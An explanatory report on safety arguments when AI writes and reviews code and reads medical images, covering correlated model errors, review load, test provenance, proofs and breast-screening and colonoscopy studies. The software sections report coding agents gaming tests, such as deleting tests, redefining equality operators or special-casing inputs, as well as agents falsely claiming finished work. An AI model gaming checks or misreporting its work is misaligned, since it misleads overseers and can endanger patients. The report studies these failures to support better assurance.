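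P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

This has the same structure as the covariance formula, with a term for how often each model errs and another for how far the errors coincide. In this comparison, a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Choosing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so a modest reduction in it had little effect. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, which is a good reason to measure the pair you plan to use.

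A checker's ability can matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the program. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems, then reviewed their own programs and the other's. The reviewer could rewrite a program but not run it.

| Author | Solved without review | After GPT-5.5's review | After Claude's review |
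|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 corrected 21 of its own 33 failed programs, so a model can find many of its own mistakes. Claude corrected 26 of the same 33. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it corrected 3 and broke 13 that had worked. A company that chose GPT-5.5 to review Claude's code merely because it was a different model would have ended up with worse code.

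*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some evidence for mixing reviewers. Thirty pieces of AI-written work contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability. Ghanem's ratio also requires knowing whether a reviewer tends to miss the author's natural mistakes. The experiment doesn't measure this because its errors were planted. It shows only how much reviewers overlap with each other.

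### Three or more checks

With more than two checks, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the checks fail at once. Suppose three checks each fail half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated. If the three were fully independent, they would all fail together an eighth of the time. But if the third fails only when exactly one of the other two does, all three never fail together, and if it fails only when the other two both fail or both pass, all three fail together a quarter of the time.

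*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a gap of this kind among 67 language models on mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2%. That 5.2% was only 17 problems, so a few wrong entries in the answer key would account for much of the difference.

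*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI models judging the same items provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. If the pump manufacturer added more AI reviewers, the number of approvals would grow much faster than the strength of the evidence.

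### People and deterministic tools

People's errors also correlate, as Knight and Leveson showed, but Ghanem replies that the case for special concern about AI requires only that errors correlate less between a person and a model than between two models. He expects this because people and models learn from different material in different ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) supports this indirectly. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human forecasters answered different questions, and neither figure compares a person with a model. Ghanem accepts that a human reviewer's independence also needs measuring, and that reading the model's verdict first can weaken it.

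Deterministic tools, which apply fixed rules rather than learning from examples, are a better-established source of independence. The pump manufacturer could use a programming language feature that stores a unit with every number and rejects milligrams where the code requires micrograms. It would catch the thousandfold error in the dose limit whichever model wrote the code and however many AI reviewers had approved it. It would not catch a limit in the right unit that the author had copied from a faulty data sheet. Ghanem makes the same point about analysers, automated crash tests and mathematical proofs, which are independent of the model for the faults they cover but cannot show whether the specification is correct.

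He also labels his broadest claim a hypothesis. As of July 2026, researchers had measured shared failures between pairs of programs and between models judging other models, but nobody had directly measured whether models that build, defend and test the same software fail together across all three jobs. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI review of AI-written code was already growing rapidly in 2025, and counts tens of thousands of cases in which one product reviewed another's work. Public records rarely reveal which model a product uses, so two products with different names may be running the same one.

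## What do code review and passing tests show when AI writes the code?

Safety cases for software often cite records showing that a person reviewed each change and that the finished program passed its tests. Concluding from these records that the code is correct requires assuming that the reviewer could read and understand each change, that any mistakes looked like the ones reviewers know, and that a program that passes its tests works. These assumptions were never entirely true, even when people wrote all the code. Researchers have begun to measure how far they hold when AI writes most of it.

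### Can reviewers keep up?

The most detailed evidence comes from a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. The number of reviewers grew too, but more slowly, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

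| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. By a rough calculation, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to 245. People at this company were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew much faster. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Some of these approvals may still have followed a careful reading.

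*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Yet 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code. Both answers can be true if careful reviewers limit how much code their agents write, but a survey of self-reported habits can't establish whether they do.

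Code review also doesn't cover what the agent did while writing the code. Among the 105 careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types this way more often than other developers did. The respondents were volunteers from social media and a paid survey site, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. The percentages may therefore not be typical of developers in general.

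The trend in public code is more encouraging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the code, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is safer for an assurance argument, because a developer who misunderstood the requirement will probably have passed the misunderstanding on to the agent.

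The amount of automation seems to matter too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, which suggests a few prolific people accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the heaviest apparent automation, the rate was below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can explain only part of the shortfall.

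### Do stable revert rates settle the matter?

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. He and colleagues found that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even as human review decreased. Developers also didn't seem to spend more time repairing AI-written changes. In the two weeks after merging one, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. If human review had been the only thing preventing a large number of serious faults, both measures should have got worse.

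Revert rates are poor at detecting smaller changes in quality. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. In an invented example, 2% of pull requests contain a serious fault, a tenth of those are reverted, and teams revert another 1% for unrelated reasons such as a change of plan. The revert share is then 1.2%. If serious faults become twice as common, it rises only to 1.4%, and a small drop in unrelated reverts would hide the increase. AI may also make patching so easy that developers undo fewer changes whatever their quality.

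He and colleagues also point out that the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written and may have labelled the safer ones. They add that counting reverts misses customer incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They rightly conclude only that they have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. By Bloomfield and Rushby's test for evidence, a flat revert rate would be surprising if quality had collapsed, but nearly as likely after a modest decline as after none. An infusion pump with a wrong limit for a drug that the ward uses twice a year would probably pass both of the study's checks.

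### Errors that look like success

Experienced reviewers look first where people tend to make mistakes. Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that this experience is a poor guide to AI-written code, because such code tends to fail quietly. His example is a function that saves data and then reports "ok". If the save fails, the function should raise an error. The version he considers typical of AI catches the error, logs it and reports "ok" anyway. On a pump, a technician could see a message that the new dose limit had been saved while the old one remained in force.

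Parris suspects that training is the cause, since people who rate a model's code penalize a crash more heavily than a wrong answer. He did not test that explanation, but he did test whether the pattern is more common in AI-written code. He ran a rule-based scanner on 955 files that a public dataset attributes to AI agents and on 955 human-written files in the same languages and of similar sizes. The scanner reported 415 high-severity findings in the AI files (0.435 per file) and 231 in the human files (0.242 per file). The rate was higher for the AI files in all three languages: JavaScript, Python and TypeScript.

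The largest gap was in error handling, where the scanner found 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The human files had more failures in supervising background tasks (96 against 80), and the two were about equal on several other checks. These mixed results make it less likely that the scanner was merely flagging AI code for its style.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Parris set the severity ratings by rule of thumb and accepts that some flagged code is harmless in context. The AI files came from 135 repositories and the human files from 279, so a few badly written projects could have had more influence on the AI figure. A single file did distort his earlier pilot study, accounting for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript. In that pilot, AI and human Python files had almost the same rate. He also did not match the files by the software's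 purpose, although a web page and a payment system may reasonably handle errors differently.

Parris's result also doesn't establish the claim about reviewers, because he did not measure how often they miss these faults. The human files contained the same kinds of fault, so reviewers have met them before. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives the claim some indirect support. In it, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Reviewers may catch a different share of faults in AI code than in human code, but none of these studies measured the difference.

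An AI reviewer may miss faults that a fixed-rule scanner catches. Parris asked one AI model to apply the scanner's checks to three files. The scanner had recorded 22 failed checks in those files, and the model marked 17 of them as passed. The sample is tiny and covers only one model, but the result is a reason to use a fixed-rule scanner for this kind of fault, especially as scanners take few resources to run.

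### Where the tests came from

How much a passing test shows depends on where its expected result came from, as in the earlier infusion pump example. Suppose a requirement limits a drug to 500 micrograms an hour, but the pump's code stores the limit as 500 milligrams.

| How the tests and code were made | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| Someone writes the tests from the requirement, without seeing the code | A test requests 1 milligram an hour and expects a refusal. The pump accepts, so the test fails and exposes the error. |
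| A model writes the tests after reading the code | A test requests 500 milligrams an hour and expects the pump to accept. It does, so the test passes. |
| A model revises the code until it passes tests it can see | A test requests 1 milligram an hour and expects a refusal. The model adds a rule that refuses exactly 1 milligram. The test passes, and the pump still accepts 2 milligrams. |

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) used real bugs to study the arrangement in the first row. Language models had to work out expected results from written requirements, without access to the program. Their answers agreed more with the requirements than with the program's behaviour, which is what a tester wants when the program is faulty. Accuracy varied a good deal between bugs and between models.

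*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes two studies by Konstantinou and colleagues, which found that AI-written tests tend to record what a program does instead of what it should do. Tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that giving the model a written description of the intended behaviour helps only a little, and that people still need to check the expected results.

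Tests written from existing code are useful for warning engineers when a later change alters the program's behaviour. But they can also make errors harder to fix. If someone corrects the pump's limit to 500 micrograms, the test in the second row will fail, and a hurried engineer or an agent may respond by putting the error back.

Programmers have long considered it good practice to write tests before code, because this prevents anyone from fitting the tests to the code. But a coding agent that can see the tests may write code just to pass them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes two benchmarks that look for this behavior. SpecBench shows agents some of the tests and withholds others, and the gap between the two scores widens as the amount of code grows. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted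 tests, and others redefined basic operators, which can make a comparison such as "equals" succeed whatever the values are.

A manufacturer can protect itself by having someone write tests from the requirements and hiding some of them from the agent. The hidden tests lose their value if engineers keep giving the agent the results, because it can then fit the code to those tests too.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

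The gap between passing tests and acceptable code is easiest to measure on benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

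The maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the grader. Some rejections were a matter of taste, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. After adjusting for this, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the grader.

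Half overstates how many passing patches are faulty, because the maintainers rejected some for verbose code or departures from a project's style, and not only for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies that looked only at whether patches were correct. In one, 12.75% of 251 AI-written patches were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong. A safety argument should therefore allow for roughly one faulty patch in ten rather than one in two. Poor style still matters because it makes the next review harder.

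All these figures describe older models. The newest in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the style problems.

The tests themselves are sometimes faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an audit of a related benchmark, in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks. They withdrew 73 because of problems with the tests or the testing environment, most often insufficient tests. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject an equally good alternative.

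Tests can check some of what maintainers look for. *SWE-Gate* (2026) pairs each repair task with an extra engineering requirement and a test for it. Each task also includes an example repair that fixes the bug but breaks the requirement, which proves that the ordinary test would miss the violation.

### A better score without safer code

Coding standards for cars tell engineers how to avoid dangerous constructions, and companies use automated checkers to enforce them. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO, a company that makes automotive software, and compared its output with the company's own production code. They used 822 functions and a set of simple checkers that search for patterns in the text, such as a missing test for an empty pointer. (A pointer is a stored memory address, and a program that follows an empty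 one may crash.)

In C code, AUMOVIO's engineers averaged 2.45 coding-rule violations per function, and the best AI model averaged 1.22. At face value, the model's code was more compliant than the engineers' code, which was already in production vehicles.

Zinovyeva and colleagues reject this interpretation because the models added defensive checks throughout, which lower the violation count wherever they appear. An engineer may leave out a check because another part of the program already guarantees that the pointer is valid, but the checkers can't detect that guarantee, so they count a violation. The extra checks may even do harm in a car's computer, because they use memory and make the code's running time harder to predict. In C++, where the rules depended more on AUMOVIO's own design conventions, the engineers did better, with 0.84 coding violations per function against 1.25 for the best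 model.

The models had another advantage because their prompts contained the rules that the checkers used for scoring. The engineers had written their code before the assistant existed. A high score may therefore show mainly that a model can follow a list of patterns in its prompt.

The explanation about defensive checks comes from inspecting the code. The study includes no compilation or test results, so it doesn't show whether the generated code was less safe than the engineers' code. It does show that the score can't be used to tell. The nine developers who tried the assistant for two weeks seem to have been cautious about its output. Only one said that it always conformed to the rules, while five said most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never.

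### Machine-checked proof as replacement evidence

A mathematical proof about a program can avoid much of this trouble, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs an ideal job for AI, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again. Until recently, verification took too much work to be practical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

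In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs, written by the AI model Claude, about 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz. This Google project looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs through small test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and establish that each exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing could show this only for the inputs tried.

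*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than five years to read them. Nobody has to, because the checker's accuracy doesn't drop over a long proof, and it is no more likely to miss a familiar-looking error than an unfamiliar one. In some cases Claude found and patched bugs before completing the proof, including bugs that had gone undetected for years.

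An argument that relies on these proofs still makes assumptions, and the largest is now that the specification, the statement being proved, is the right one. An image library that never crashes could still turn every picture upside down, and a pump that never crashes could still store a dose limit a thousand times too high. A manufacturer that wants assurance about doses has to specify a property about doses, and someone has to read that specification as carefully as reviewers once read the code, though it should be much shorter. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the 239 test programs never use.

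The 64-megabyte bound adds an assumption that no larger input will arrive. The engineers of Ariane 5 relied on a similar limit when they left the horizontal velocity value unprotected. This bound is explicit, however, and the product can easily enforce it by refusing larger inputs before they reach the library. The safety case should record why the product refuses them, so that nobody later removes the check as unnecessary.

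The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processor designs, and running on a mathematical model of Linux. Because Claude worked on the compiled code, the proofs do not depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. But compiling the same library for a different processor produces different machine code, which the proofs do not cover. They also do not cover unpatched copies or later releases of the library.

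Finally, the argument depends on the proof checker and on how people use it. Kleppmann describes the checker as a small, verified piece of code, and safety standards have procedures for deciding how far to trust such a tool. A valid proof of the wrong statement is a more likely problem. In *Updates*, a blog about the proof language Lean, gasstationmanager (2026) warns against trusting an AI-written proof merely because it compiles. The blogger keeps the statements in a separate directory and uses other tools to confirm that the proofs establish exactly those statements.

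Anthropic made a similar comparison when its agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a comparison tool confirmed that the theorem matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Mathematicians had already agreed on what that theorem should say, but no shared library contains the right dose limits for a manufacturer's pump.

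## What changes when AI replaces one reader of a medical image?

Breast screening services, like software teams, rely on one person checking another's work. Their records make it easier to test what happens when AI replaces one of them. Women return for later screening, and some develop symptoms in between, so researchers can later see which X-rays came from women who turned out to have cancer.

The UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, or breast X-ray, every three years. It uses double reading, in which two readers examine each woman's images and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a panel makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want to recall the woman.

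A hospital might argue that an AI second reader is at least as accurate as the person it replaces and that nothing else changes, so the service will find at least as many cancers. The first premise has good support. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on mammograms from 115,973 women. The model alone flagged 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, while the first human reader flagged 43.7%. It also wrongly flagged slightly more women without cancer, 5.7% against 4.8%. When they replaced one of the two readers with the model, the number of cancers flagged before arbitration rose by 18% to 20%, depending on the centre's arbitration rule.

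The second premise is weaker, because a flag leads to a recall only if it gets through arbitration:

share of cancers recalled = share that at least one reader flags × share of those that remain after arbitration

A better model raises the first factor, but the second depends on how arbitrators respond to the model's flags, which testing the model alone can't measure. Two readers who miss different cancers should find more between them, as the earlier covariance formula predicts, but they will disagree about each extra one, and someone has to resolve that disagreement correctly.

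### What arbitration did to the extra finds

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured both factors for the same Google model. They selected 50,000 women from two London centres and, after exclusions, analysed 45,602. The human arm used the original decisions of each woman's two readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second's with the model's. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. In the AI arm, they could see the boxes the model had drawn around suspicious areas.

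The study counted cancers found at the original screening, interval cancers (those found through symptoms after a clear result), and cancers found at the next screening round. In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two readers flagged the woman.

| Group | Number | Human arm before | Human arm after | AI arm before | AI arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
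| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer, wrongly flagged | 44,879 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers and the human arm had flagged 21. After arbitration, 12 remained flagged in the AI arm and 8 in the human arm, which reduced the difference from 23 women to 4. Arbitration kept 38% of the flagged interval cancers in the human arm and 27% in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

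The AI arm was nevertheless noninferior overall, which means the data rule out its being worse than the human arm by more than a preset margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous, given that the human arm found only 48.0% of all the cancers. (The figure is low because the total includes cancers that nobody noticed at the time, some of which may not have been visible.) The AI arm found 49.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better, so even the low end is well within the margin. The AI arm also recalled slightly fewer women without cancer.

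This study therefore gives reasonable support for using the model to maintain a hospital's detection rate with fewer readers. It does not support buying the model to find cancers earlier, although the standalone results would have encouraged a hospital to expect that. Google employees co-wrote both papers.

### Were the arbitrators wrong?

The arbitrators overruled the model on 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who did not, so about 96% of these decisions were correct. Accepting all the overruled flags would have meant about 25 more recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with the AI arm's actual rate of about 5 recalls per cancer.

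Some of the 93 flags were also right only by luck. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of these women, and the model marked the wrong place for 36 of those women. A recall might still have led to a diagnosis, but the doctors would have looked first at the wrong part of the breast.

In another 24 women, the model had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still dismissed the mark. One possible reason is that readers often had a woman's earlier mammograms, while the model analysed only the current ones. A reader who saw no change since the last screening had some grounds for overruling the model. The display also gave no score or reason for any box. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the model, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so arbitrators with more experience might treat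 its flags differently.

Simulated arbitration can miss this behaviour. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied 6,904 photographs of the retina. Three specialists labelled each photograph without seeing the model's output. When the model and one specialist disagreed, the simulation used a second specialist's existing label as the final decision. Pairing the model with a specialist roughly halved the number of human readings, with no significant loss of accuracy for two of the three diseases. But because the second specialist hadn't seen the model's output, the simulation couldn't show whether an arbitrator would discount a flag that came from AI. Warren and colleagues measured what people did when they could see the AI's boxes.

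### The work that moves to arbitration

If AI had replaced one reader, arbitrations would have risen by 142% (from 891 to 2,158) at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, but by 22% (from 2,558 to 3,125) at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Human readers at the second centre already flagged more women, and its panel already reviewed all of them. The model performed similarly at both centres, so most of the difference came from how people worked. A hospital that cites one centre's figures in its own safety case assumes it has the same arbitration rule.

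Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five single readings. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives about 34%, and Kelly and colleagues arrived at 32% for five centres. Even a 32% reduction would be a large saving in a country with 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

The saving may not go to the people who do the extra arbitration, since some centres let radiographers do first readings but not arbitrate. The study's arbitrators also worked in batches of ten cases outside normal hours, so the study doesn't show how well they would do with more than twice as many arbitrations in an ordinary working week. Expecting them to do as well assumes that reviewers have enough capacity, the same assumption that fails when AI writes code faster than people can read it.

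### Second readers who correct AI more often

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as the first reader instead of the second. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for the mammograms of 220 women, which made 1,760 double readings because the study counted each breast separately. They could see what the first reader had marked and made the final decision, without arbitration. The study randomized whether the first reader was a radiologist or a commercial model, and whether the second reader knew which.

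The second readers were more willing to correct the model than to correct a radiologist. When first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI rather than a radiologist. Yet final accuracy was lower with AI first (80.8%) than with a radiologist first (85.0%).

These results are compatible because the second readers had many more errors to correct when the model read first. For every 1,000 breasts without cancer, the model wrongly flagged about 285, while the radiologists wrongly flagged about 155. After the second reading, the number of false alarms fell to about 205 with AI first, which was still more than the 164 with a radiologist first.

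Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the model had correctly flagged. They dismissed no cancers that a radiologist had flagged. Sossavi and colleagues point to similar evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists during real screening. The AI's flags carried less weight in consensus discussions there than the radiologists' flags did. The dismissals that Warren and colleagues observed were therefore probably not due only to their study's artificial conditions.

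Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. A software update that removed the "AI" label from the screen could therefore change a hospital's results even if the model stayed the same.

The absolute figures are a poor guide to ordinary screening. Of the 220 women, 85 (39%) had cancer, compared with about 0.6% expected in a screening population, and readers who keep seeing cancers may become more vigilant. The readers also had no earlier mammograms to consult. Even after Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for the usual cancer rate, AI-first reading would have recalled 208 of every 1,000 women, about five times as many as in either arm of the London study. The comparison between AI-first and human-first reading is more reliable because the order was random. One author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that sells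 the model. The company is unlikely to have wanted the drop in accuracy, but the paper's emphasis on closer scrutiny of AI is more favorable to the product.

The best evidence that AI can improve a whole screening pathway comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial in which AI sorted women by risk to decide how their images would be read. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial, whose full analysis included 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under double reading. A hospital that simply replaces its second reader with AI has a different pathway and can't assume it will get the same results.

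### Does a clinician's unaided skill stay the same?

The AI arm in London combined the model's output with first human readings from a period when the second reader was also a person. This also assumes that the first reader will keep reading in the same way, and equally well, after years of working alongside AI. The infusion pump's safety case makes a similar assumption about the nurse, who must be able to judge a dose without help.

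The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021, on some days but not others. Among 19 experienced doctors working without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

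The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but other explanations are harder to exclude. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggests that this workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits.

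Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed before and after, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the two centres with the largest falls started with the highest rates, so part of the decline could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

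The detection rate in the AI-assisted examinations was 25.3%, also below the old unassisted rate, which is another reason for caution. If doctors had lost some skill but the AI was making up for it, one might expect a rate at least as high as before. A change in patients or workload would lower both new rates, but so would a loss of attention that the AI only partly made up for, and the study can't separate these possibilities.

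*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
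|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while using AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting learning or deskilling. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this paper and the Polish one, so the difference is not a dispute between opposing groups of researchers.

The two results don't directly conflict. The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI.

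Their trial also can't rule out a moderate lasting effect. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval allows for a fall in the experienced doctors' rate from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group was also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Doctors estimated polyp size themselves, and the measure is less well established than the adenoma detection rate. Together, the two studies make a temporary effect plausible but don't establish it, and there is little evidence of a permanent one.

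### Which control group?

If working with AI does lower unaided performance, it also affects the trials that showed AI to be useful. In many trials the control group is supposed to represent ordinary care. But the doctors who examine the control patients may be using AI on their other patients. The Polish figures show how much the choice of comparison could matter:

| Comparison for the AI-assisted rate of 25.3% | Rate | Apparent effect of AI |
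|---|---|---|
| Unassisted examinations in the same months | 22.4% | +2.9 points |
| Unassisted examinations before AI arrived | 28.4% | −3.1 points |

The first comparison keeps the season, workload and staff the same, so researchers normally prefer it. But if the AI caused a decline, reversing that decline counts as a benefit of the AI. The second comparison avoids that problem but mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed, including the suspension of screening.

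Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI's benefit in earlier trials could be partly explained by control doctors who had become worse at finding adenomas after using AI. They cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. A six-point fall in the control groups would account for most of that increase. Zhou rightly replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking whether the control doctors in each trial had used AI. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

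A trial could address the problem by including a control group of doctors who have never worked with the AI and recording every doctor's performance before the AI is introduced. Randomising patients or days within one clinic isn't enough, because the same doctors work in both arms. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. These trials would need to measure doctors' unaided performance both soon after they stop using the AI and months later.

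### What a fallback plan assumes

A hospital's safety case may rely on staff carrying on without the AI if it fails. The evidence that they can is often their performance before the AI was introduced. The Polish study measured unaided work during a period of regular AI use, so it is a reason not to rely on those earlier figures for a sudden failure, such as a cyberattack. The Norwegian study is more relevant to a planned, permanent withdrawal. It gives some reassurance that doctors return to roughly their old level, but its averages could hide a few weeks of worse performance at the start.

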